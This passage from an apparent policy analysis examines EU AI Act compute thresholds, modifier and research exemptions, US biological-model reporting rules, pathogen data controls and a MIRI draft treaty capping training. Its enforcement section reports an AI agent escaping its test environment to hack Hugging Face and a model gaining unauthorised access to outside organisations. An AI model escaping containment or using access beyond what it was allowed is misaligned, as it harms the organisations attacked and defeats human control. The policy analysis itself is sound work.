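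The Act places further duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market. These providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft and misuse.

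Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. The conditions are strict, and research groups could fail to meet them without realising. A licence does not qualify if it is limited to research or non-commercial use, or if it is free for academics but not for companies.

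### The presumption at 10^25

A general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main run starts, so notice may be due before the model has been trained.

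The guidelines specify which compute counts toward the total. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. If it distils a large model into a small one, it need not count the compute used to train the large one, so a capable small model can stay below the threshold. The same is probably true in California.

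A provider can rebut the presumption, but it carries the burden of proof. With its notification, it may submit evidence, such as benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because in its view the risk still exists and the provider has to keep managing it.

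The systemic-risk duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, it releases the provider only from the date of its decision, and the provider must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects them, the provider has been subject to the duties since the model met the condition.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it concludes the model is as capable as the leading ones or has a comparable impact. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Act lists seven criteria for the decision, including the model's size, the quality of its training data and its number of users. After six months, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation if it has new reasons. *Legal Considerations* describes the EU's threshold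 as sufficient but not necessary for classification, whereas the threshold in Executive Order 14110's numerical test was both sufficient and necessary.

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models. If a genome model does not count as general-purpose, the Commission cannot use this power to place it in the upper tier, however dangerous it might be. The EU's chapter on models therefore leaves much the same gap that Governor Newsom identified in SB 1047.

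### System C and the one-third test

The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, it does so only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

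A third of System C's 3 × 10^26 FLOP is 10^26 FLOP. The radiology firm used 5 × 10^22 FLOP, one two-thousandth of that amount, so it does not become the provider of a general-purpose model.

If the firm does not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. System C is below the first figure by a factor of about 67.

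The result can change if the firm starts from a smaller model.

| Original model | Amount that makes the modifier a provider | Does 5 × 10^22 FLOP exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as in System C | 10^26 FLOP | no |
| compute unknown, systemic risk | about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | no |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | no |
| 10^23 FLOP | about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | yes |
| compute unknown, no systemic risk | about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | yes |

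With the same amount of fine-tuning, the firm becomes a provider if the original model took less than 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A company can therefore take on more duties by choosing a weaker model, which seems odd. The Commission reasons that a smaller model needs less compute to learn from a given amount of new data, so the same compute represents a bigger change. The firm would only have to document its own modification, cover the data it added in a copyright policy and a published summary, and appoint a representative if it were based outside the EU. It could also argue that heavy fine-tuning had left the model too narrow to count as general-purpose. A firm that met the test by modifying a systemic-risk model would have all the duties of the upper tier.

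The draft guidelines set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for modifications, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The radiology firm's fine-tuning for System C used more than 15 times that amount, so the draft would have made the firm a provider, even though the fine-tuning was light compared with the original model's training. Of all the changes in the final text, the move to a relative test probably did the most to help medical companies that adapt large models.

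A firm might fine-tune a model through the original developer's online service without holding the model's weights (its learned parameters). The original developer might then be responsible for the modification, because the Commission says that control of the weights may help to decide who made it.

The other complication is that some developers may refuse to offer a model in the EU. If a developer clearly excludes EU distribution and use, and the radiology firm builds the model into a product that it sells there anyway, the Commission considers the firm to be the model's provider, regardless of how much fine-tuning it did. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the firm would have to meet the systemic-risk duties, which could be expensive, for a network it did not build and may not be able to inspect. A medical company should therefore check the territorial terms of a licence before it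 calculates its fine-tuning compute.

If the original developer builds the radiology assistant itself, the Commission treats the assistant as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer does not have to notify the Commission of a new model, but its existing duties, including continuous risk assessment, extend to the assistant.

### The exemptions for scientific research

Article 2(6) of the Act excludes AI systems and models, including their output, developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

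Under Article 2(8), the developer of System A can train the classifier and test it on stored X-rays without complying with the Act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which may include a trial on patients in a working hospital, and it ends when the developer sells the product.

System B fits Article 2(6) better, at least at first. The exemption does not mention universities or non-profits, so a drug company that uses its own genome model only to search for new treatments has a good claim to it. The claim is weaker when the model has other users, because research must be the model's "sole purpose". A hospital that uses the model to decide whether a patient's BRCA1 variant is dangerous is using it for diagnosis. A company that sells the model to both laboratories and clinics can hardly say that research is its sole purpose.

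The exemption is less clear for a supplier that sells only to laboratories. The supplier could argue that its customers only do research and that the Article does not forbid charging them. A regulator could reply that the supplier's own purpose is commercial, and that the exemption protects scientists rather than those who sell them tools. The supplier's reading seems closer to the Article's wording, but building a business on it would be risky without guidance from the Commission or a court.

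Developers who release a model for anyone to download can use a research-only licence to support the claim that its sole purpose is science, but that licence disqualifies the model from the open-source relief. If the research claim fails and the model is general-purpose, the developer must meet every basic duty. A university might also argue that it never placed the model on the market, since the Act applies that phrase to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", even when the supply is free. But the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include uploading it to a public repository.

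A general-purpose model does not qualify for the research exemption in Article 2(6) merely because scientists use it. Chemists may ask a commercial chatbot about reactions, but its developer did not build it solely for research, so the developer's duties still apply. A company that adapts the chatbot for chemists needs its own exemption.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's AI Office, which handles enforcement, can demand information, then evaluate a model, and then require changes. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

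Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and put extra questions to providers of models with systemic risk. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some of the most advanced developers had received questions about security, outside evaluators and the monitoring of released models. More than 30 companies received requests about copyright. This suggests that the basic tier, which a hospital's language model would enter, is much wider than the systemic-risk tier.

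The research exemption soon became an issue in enforcement. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman's warning in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

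According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers argue that the research exemption means the Act does not apply to testing. In their view, an agent that breaks out during a test before release is still part of a development activity under Article 2(8).

The Commission considers that a general-purpose model's life begins with the main training run, and that providers must manage systemic risk throughout it. It can also argue that an agent's attack on real companies looks like a test in real-world conditions, even if nobody planned one. Research by Pistillo, cited in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), offers the Commission some support. The research concludes that the Act applies to AI systems that companies use internally, with only narrow exceptions.

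The outcome will affect scientific tools because Article 2(8) applies the same wording to frontier laboratories and university hospitals. If the Commission or the courts narrow its exemption so that the Act covers escaped agents, a team testing an X-ray classifier could lose some protection too. The least disruptive solution would be to rely on the provision that removes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. This would distinguish an agent that hacks another company from a classifier running on stored images, which affects nobody outside the laboratory.

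### Whether 10^25 is too low

When legislators set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, very few models met it. In a Q&A from early 2025, the European Commission still described systemic-risk models as the work of "a handful of companies" and put the cost of reaching the threshold in the tens of millions of euros. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months.

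Critics can point out that the Act's own definition limits systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that barely passes 10^25 may now be far behind the leaders, yet the law presumes that it is among them. Erben, Negele and colleagues, who otherwise defend compute thresholds, recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, which would match the American figure, and reviewing it periodically.

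Article 51(3) lets the Commission make this change without a new law. The Commission must adjust the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and it can add benchmarks and other indicators. But there is no formula or timetable, and Ansari still gave 10^25 as the current figure in September 2026. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now but asks for an optional test based on capabilities. It concedes that benchmarks quickly become too easy and go out of use.

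Defenders of the current threshold reply that the presumption is rebuttable. A low threshold brings a model to the Commission's attention, and the provider can then show that the model is weak. Because the standard follows the most advanced models, this should become easier each year for any given model. Defenders can add that setting the threshold too high is more dangerous than setting it too low. Ansari's *Beyond Training* gives an example in which an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design takes only 10^24 in another that does more computing when it is used.

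Rebuttal can handle an occasional misfit, but it is a poor substitute for updating the compute threshold. The Act allows it only "exceptionally", and the provider has to meet a demanding standard and carry out the duties while it waits. If most models above the threshold are no longer among the most advanced, the Commission will have to examine many supposed exceptions. A higher threshold would exclude old, weak models and an added capability benchmark would cover small, strong ones, and Article 51(3) permits both changes.

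This argument matters little for narrow medical and scientific tools. A single-task model can use 10^25 FLOP and remain outside both tiers, because the presumption applies only to general-purpose models. The 10^23 figure and the meaning of generality should matter more to developers of narrow tools.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would affect companies that build on large models, though. The model behind System C would still exceed it three times over. But if a radiology firm had chosen a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the model's supplier would no longer have to test it for systemic risks or report serious incidents to the AI Office, unless the Commission designated the model. The firm would still be entitled to the basic documentation.

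## Biological models: a lower threshold for scientific tools

California and the EU wrote their rules with general-purpose models in mind, and neither set of rules clearly covers System B, the genome model. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. That threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the 10^26 set for AI models in general. The order lasted less than 15 months, but it is a useful test of whether a rule can treat some narrow scientific tools as a security risk without burdening ordinary biology.

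### The order's two thresholds

The order, as issued by the White House, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", defined as broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The department had to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until it defined them, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if it was trained "using primarily biological sequence data". The words "any model" suggest that developers had to report a biological model even if it was too small or too specialised to fit the main definition.

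The order does not explain the lower number, but the concern behind it was familiar. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, an analysis by Georgetown University's CSET, notes that people could exploit biological design tools to create pathogens or toxins, or to evade the screening meant to catch them. The Federation of American Scientists' account of an expert roundtable (FAS, 2026) distinguishes general-purpose models, which can spread knowledge to more people, from specialised biological tools, which may increase the harm that skilled people can do.

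Biological models also use much less compute than chatbots. The largest in Epoch AI's survey, xTrimoPGLM-100B, took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly as many as the language model GPT-3 three years earlier. Under a single threshold of 10^26, a developer could have trained a biological model with more than 160 times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B without having to report it. The order made a crude correction for this by setting a separate, lower threshold for biological models.

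The company would have had to describe its training activities, including its protection against theft and sabotage, and say who held the model's weights and how they guarded them. It would also have had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. The order did not require a licence or stop anyone from publishing a model.

Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance, a company had to report only the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on certain risks, so a company that had done no tests had nothing to report. For biology, the risk named in the order was that a model could lower the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors. That test suits a chatbot used by novices better than it suits System B, where the main worry is what the model might add to an expert's abilities.

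The order required only "companies" to report models, but it required individuals and other organisations, as well as companies, to report large computing clusters. Both academic and industrial laboratories build large biological models. A non-profit such as the Arc Institute, which built Evo 2, the genome model behind System B, could have argued that it was not a company and did not have to report.

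### Which models the lower threshold covered

Epoch AI surveyed nearly a hundred biological models and named only one, xTrimoPGLM-100B, as exceeding the threshold of 10^23 operations. Tsinghua University and a Chinese biotechnology company trained it, so an American reporting duty would probably not have covered it. But more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Epoch AI also found that training compute in the field had grown by a factor of eight to ten each year. At that rate, a model at 10^22 would have a successor above the threshold in about a year.

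Larger models followed, including EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3. ESM3 represents a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function. Researchers supply part of this information and the model fills in the rest, so they can use it to predict the structure of a known protein or design a new one. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) puts the training compute of ESM3's largest version at 10^24 FLOP.

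The smallest version needs more care. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to it, although they give it only 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens. The usual formula gives a much lower result:

6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 771 × 10^9 ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

The higher figure almost certainly belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters, because training would otherwise have had to pass over the data about 165 times to reach it.

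| Model | Training compute | Compared with 10^23 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, smallest version | about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP | about 1/15 | about 1/15,000 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | about 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 times | about 1/170 |
| ESM3, largest version | about 10^24 FLOP | 10 times | about 1/100 |
| System B | 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP | about 22 times | about 1/44 |

All three of the larger models exceed the biological threshold, and none comes close to the general one. EvolutionaryScale offers the larger versions of ESM3 only through an online service with safety filtering, while researchers can download the smallest and run it themselves. The lower threshold would have covered the larger version but not the downloadable one, whose use the company cannot supervise. The larger version is probably better at difficult tasks, so there was some reason to cover it, but compute was a poor guide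 to how easily somebody could misuse the model.

System A, the chest X-ray classifier, was clearly outside the order because its training compute is tiny and X-rays are images rather than biological sequences. The word "sequence" excluded medical imaging, which a broader phrase such as "biological data" might have covered. The company that trained the original model behind System C, the radiology assistant, would have had to report because the training used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The order did not specify whether a firm that fine-tuned such a model also had to report.

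The word "primarily" caused a different problem, because a model could be trained on a large amount of biological data and still fall outside the lower threshold. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations on scientific material that included protein and DNA databases. Biological data made up less than half of its training data, so the lower threshold probably didn't cover it. The training data for a general model trained with 10^25 operations could include every known protein sequence and still be mostly text.

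A developer could have exploited this wording. If System B's developer had added slightly more text than DNA to the training data, the total would have roughly doubled and biological sequences would have become a minority of the tokens. The compute would have risen to about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, still far below 10^26. Neither threshold would have applied, even though the model would have learned from just as much DNA. Doubling a training run is expensive, but an organisation might do it if it wanted a model that could discuss biology as well as analyse it.

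### The proposed rule and the revocation

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed permanent reporting rules (Federal Register, 2024). Anyone planning a training run above 10^26 operations within six months would have had to notify the department each quarter and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. This wording would also have made clear that the radiology firm did not have to report System C, because its own run used only 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

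The proposal left biological models to "a separate survey". It estimated that no more than 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. That averages at least 333 hours per company, or about eight weeks of one person's time.

The department's assurance that small organisations would be unaffected depended on the higher threshold. A hundred A100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would reach 10^23 operations in about three months, and a well-funded research institute could afford that. If the department had asked biological developers for similar reports, eight weeks of work would have been a minor burden for a drug company but a noticeable one for a university laboratory.

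President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This removed the only compute threshold for biological models in American law, four months after the department had proposed to address those models separately.

### How strong the evidence of danger is

A lower threshold makes sense only if some biological models are dangerous despite their narrow scope. Pannu (2025), a physician and biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told a House subcommittee in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* that current models have some capabilities that people might misuse, but also "significant performance limitations". Pannu added that experts have no comprehensive shared understanding of which capabilities matter most or how to test for them.

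In the laboratory, researchers have used AI-generated genomes to make working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Pannu calls this an important proof of concept for pathogen design. This work does not show that a model can design a virus that could cause a human pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) stresses that someone has to make and test a design before anyone knows whether it works.

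Other experiments compare models' abilities with and without certain training data. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 each left out some data on viruses as a precaution. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that both models then performed worse on tasks involving the excluded kinds of virus. When some of these researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had excluded, it improved on related tasks. These results suggest that a biological model's dangerous abilities depend heavily on its training data, and that leaving data out is a limited safeguard once others can download and retrain the model.

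Qureshi and colleagues took a more theoretical approach. They divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing an agent, and judged that ESM3 might make four of them easier. They based these subjective judgements on ESM3's documentation and acknowledge that no measurements support them. They also acknowledge that their framework combines large practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and laboratory access, into a single step. Other researchers they cite consider today's biological tools unlikely to increase real-world risk.

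Expertise is becoming less of a barrier to using these tools. Teran (2026), introducing a survey of recent developments in AI and biology, writes that coding agents have made computational biology available to a much wider group of researchers. This helps hospital scientists who cannot program, but it also weakens the protection against misuse that comes from the tools being hard to use.

Safeguards for biological models are uneven. Epoch AI found that the vast majority of the models it surveyed had freely available code and weights, so their developers cannot monitor users or withdraw access. According to Pannu, developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. Many in the field have instead made voluntary commitments. In a 2024 statement on responsible protein design, more than 150 people promised, among other things, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers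 that screen orders and customers.

Strict safeguards can also obstruct legitimate work. The Congressional Research Service describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said some users had bypassed its biological safeguards, including regional restrictions. Those users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim they intended harm.

The evidence therefore justifies testing some biological models, particularly those trained on sensitive data about viruses. It gives little support for treating every biological model trained with more than 10^23 operations as dangerous. A model trained on plant genomes could exceed that threshold and still be of no use to someone planning an attack on people.

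### Whether the EU's rules cover ESM3 and Evo 2

The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act use the same 10^23 FLOP threshold, but as a sign that a model is general-purpose rather than dangerous. To meet the guidelines' second condition, a model must also be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. Hopkins argues that this condition leaves large biological models unregulated in the EU, although they could make an attack far more destructive than a chatbot could.

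Her argument draws on EU documents. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, lists biological attacks and accidents among systemic risks. The criteria for designating a systemic-risk model also mention biological sequences as a type of input or output. But these criteria apply only to general-purpose models, so they would not cover a protein model that doesn't qualify as general-purpose.

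Hopkins offers the AI Office two ways to bring biological models under the rules. One is to announce that "language" includes the language of proteins and DNA. The guidelines mention natural language only in a list of examples, and she points out that ESM3 reads and writes amino acid sequences much as a chatbot reads and writes English. Nvidia has described Evo 2 in similar terms.

The other way is the guidelines' exception for models that don't meet the usual criterion but are still general. Hopkins argues that ESM3 can communicate, store knowledge and reason within biology, the three abilities that led the Commission to choose language for its criterion. She adds that scientists can easily combine biological models by using one model's output as another's input, which gives even a fairly narrow model a wider range of uses.

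She would prefer the AI Office to publish general guidance instead of judging each model separately. Case-by-case decisions could be inconsistent, and a model that nobody brought to the AI Office's attention would remain unregulated.

Qureshi and colleagues tested this argument on ESM3 and reached a similar policy conclusion, but they are less confident about the existing law. When they examined the guidelines in 2026, these still required language, and they found that the surrounding text suggests this means human language. For instance, the Commission refers to speech as a form of language, and its examples of excluded models include models of physical systems.

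The Act itself leaves more room for their view. Even the smallest version of ESM3 exceeds the preamble's threshold of a billion parameters, and the Act does not specify whether a model can be general within a single field. ESM3 can predict structures, design sequences and annotate functions. A biologist would call these distinct tasks, but a court could reasonably conclude that they are all ways of working with proteins.

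Hopkins's reading of "language" is the weaker of her two arguments. If any meaningful sequence of symbols counts as language, chess notation and sheet music might too, and the condition would exclude very little. The exception for broadly capable models is a better fit because it depends on what a model can do and doesn't stretch the ordinary meaning of "language". It would probably apply more readily to ESM3's largest version than to System B, which works only with DNA but can both predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences.

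Opponents of inclusion can accept that some biological models are dangerous and still make a strong case. None of the Act's basic duties requires a biosecurity test, and ESM3 and System B are both below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so counting them as general-purpose would add paperwork but no safety testing. To require testing, the Commission would have to designate each model separately, by finding that its capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It is hard to compare a protein model with a chatbot in this way.

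A broad test of generality could also affect other sciences. If a model is general-purpose because it performs many tasks within one field, a large chemistry model might qualify too. The benefits at stake include faster drug discovery, better design of messenger RNA and individualised cell therapies, which the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* lists among the civilian uses of AI in biotechnology.

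Hopkins replies that the strictest duties would apply only to the most powerful models and that the Act's research exemption protects academic work. She considers ESM3's largest version commercial and therefore outside the exemption. System B is more likely to qualify if its developer offers it solely for research. The Act could then regulate the largest ESM3, a protein model that a company supervises through an online service, while exempting System B, a genome model that would be harder to control because anyone can download it.

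Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could interpret generality broadly and designate ESM3 as a systemic-risk model.
- It could revise the guidelines, either dropping the language condition or adding a test for generality within one field.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose.
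- The EU could rely on other laws, such as export controls or its proposed Biotech Act.

They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would also like the Commission to revise the guidelines. Amending the Act would take longer but would burden narrow tools the least. The Commission could then impose safety duties on a few dangerous biological models without first broadening the meaning of "general-purpose" to include them, and harmless models would not acquire copyright and documentation duties as a side effect.

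Placing a model in the upper tier would not guarantee a good assessment of its biological risks, either. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have wide discretion over how they evaluate these risks and that the AI Office can hardly compare their results. The evaluation methods were developed for chatbots, so a protein model would probably need different tests.

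### Restricting pathogen data instead

Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting a small class of data that could give a model dangerous abilities, whereas the American order and the European proposals regulate the models themselves. They would sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. The vast majority would be at BDL-0 and carry no restrictions. BDL-1 would cover general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Higher levels would cover increasingly sensitive data, up to data on changes that could make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous.

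The controls become stricter at each level. A scientist using BDL-1 data would work under managed access, with logs of who used what. At BDL-2, the scientist would need an accredited identity, and at BDL-3, they would need approval for the particular use. At the top two levels, the work would take place in a trusted research environment, a secure computing facility where scientists bring their code to the data and cannot take the data away. Staff would check results before releasing them, and the facility could refuse to release the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers already use similar facilities for patient records, though not for very large training runs.

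The restrictions would apply only to newly created data, because governments can hardly recall sequences that scientists have already copied around the world. This limit keeps the burden low but leaves existing public data available for training.

A data rule and a compute threshold affect different people, as four projects show.

| Project | Compute threshold of 10^23 for biological models | Data controls |
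|---|---|---|
| Enzyme-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP on unrestricted data | developer reports | no restrictions |
| Small model trained with 10^19 FLOP on restricted virus data | no duty | controlled access to the data |
| Laboratory that produces restricted virus data but trains no model | no duty | must classify and protect the data |
| System A, the chest X-ray classifier | no duty | no restrictions |

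Data controls are the lighter option for most medical and scientific work. Epoch AI found that viruses accounted for about 2% of the protein sequences in UniProtKB, a major database, and only some of those viruses cause disease. Even a rule covering every viral protein would leave about 98% of the database open. System B could also avoid most restrictions because its developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms.

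Virologists and vaccine developers would bear much more of the burden than under a compute threshold, because the data they need are the most likely to be restricted. Existing privacy restrictions on human genetic data give an idea of that burden. Bloomfield and colleagues note that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for such data, and that scientists find it difficult or impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteed deadlines for decisions, an independent appeal, congressional funding for the secure facilities so that small laboratories could comply, and lifting restrictions on a pathogen's data during a significant outbreak.

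The proposal also assumes that detailed measurements of what viruses do are the most sensitive data. This may be wrong, since some models make useful predictions from sequences alone. If models can learn dangerous abilities from the large stock of unrestricted sequences, the proposed levels would need revision. The proposal presents them as hypotheses for further testing. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, because a dataset published in one country is available in all the others.

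Data controls, however, can cover training runs too small for a compute threshold to catch. Training a model with a billion parameters on a billion tokens takes only 6 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1/17,000 of the order's biological threshold. If a dataset is dangerous even in a run that small, controlling access to it is far more practical than finding the computer that trains on it.

### American and British measures since the revocation

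Recent American policy focuses on the point at which a computer design becomes physical material. On 20 July 2026 the White House science office approved a new policy on hazardous biological research, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy applies when researchers plan to make or modify an agent, including one they designed by computer, in a way that meets its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service explains that the policy does not cover purely computational work, such as developing a model, unless the work involves an entity of concern, such as one in a country of concern.

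Training System B and using it to design a sequence would therefore remain unrestricted in most cases. The policy would apply once a scientist planned to build something dangerous from the design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the science office will also convene a group of agencies to monitor advances in AI and biology, including computational research.

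A White House policy added on 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service notes that this places duties on suppliers and customers, but not necessarily on the developers of biological models. An enzyme researcher only has to choose a certified supplier, whichever model produced the design. The main weaknesses are that the purchasing rule does not bind laboratories without federal funding and that, according to NIST, current screening tools may miss some AI-designed sequences. A group of scientists and companies has asked Congress to make screening mandatory for everyone.

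NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026), a press release from a congressional commission on biotechnology, announced the Web of Biological Data Act in June. The bill is mainly meant to give American researchers easier access to high-quality data. Six months earlier, Pannu told Congress that legislation then under consideration for a shared biological data system included access tiers to prevent misuse. Such a system could help ordinary researchers while protecting a small amount of sensitive data, which makes it more attractive than a control that only restricts access.

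In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has proposed that the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) monitor biological tools by regularly reviewing the scientific literature and consulting experts. This would place almost no burden on developers, but it would not oblige them to do anything if the institute found a problem. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a small study from a research hackathon, compared 14 American and four British policies with the risks of AI protein design. It found that both countries' rules are fragmented and mostly cover what happens after a model has produced its output.

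Some researchers would replace fixed thresholds with tests of what a model can do. Pannu asks Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, define the few biological capabilities that deserve oversight and revise the list at least every six months. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND report (Lee et al., 2026), proposes a similar "if-then" system, in which each hazardous capability triggers a specific policy response. According to the report, no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in this way.

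Capability tests would judge the two versions of ESM3 by what each can do, regardless of compute. They would also cover a mixed model that fell outside the order because DNA made up less than half of its training data. But someone has to test a model to know whether it needs safeguards, and testing every biological model would mostly burden the harmless ones, which are far more numerous. A regulator could reduce this burden by first asking developers whether they had trained on restricted pathogen data. The developer of a plant-genome model could answer in a sentence, while the developer of a virus model would have to submit it for testing, however small it was.

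## A draft treaty that caps training but can exempt medicine

The rules described so far require developers to report on certain training runs, document their models or assess the risks. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, would ban training runs of 10^24 FLOP or more. That threshold is a hundredth of California's and less than half the compute used to train System B, the genome model. The draft allows an international body to exempt medical technology, so the treaty's effect on medicine would depend heavily on how that body used its discretion.

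### The case for a halt

In November 2025, MIRI published the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence as AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They argue that nobody knows how to give such a system goals that are safe for people, and that one with the wrong goals could cause human extinction. They say many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%. They think even this would justify stopping progress towards superintelligence until researchers can build it safely, which might take decades.

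The draft treaty is meant to preserve the AI that people already use. Companies could go on running existing models, and developers could build new narrow ones. Its drafters considered destroying AI chips, which would give other countries more time to react if one country broke the treaty, but decided that the chips' benefits were worth keeping. They accept that bans are usually a poor way to handle a dangerous technology but make an exception for this one.

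The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially make up its Executive Council, each with a veto. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would do the daily work, including inspections and changes to the thresholds. Like the laws already described, the draft uses compute as a stand-in for capability.

### The training limits

Article IV sets different limits for new models and for further training of existing ones.

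| Compute used in the run | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10^22 FLOP | free | free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | approval and monitoring | approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | approval and monitoring | banned |
| above 10^24 FLOP | banned | banned |

The limit for new models is slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to leave a margin in case better algorithms made smaller runs more dangerous. The lower limit for existing models is meant to prevent heavy modification. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Governments could hardly stop people from using these models, but they could still enforce a limit on modifying them.

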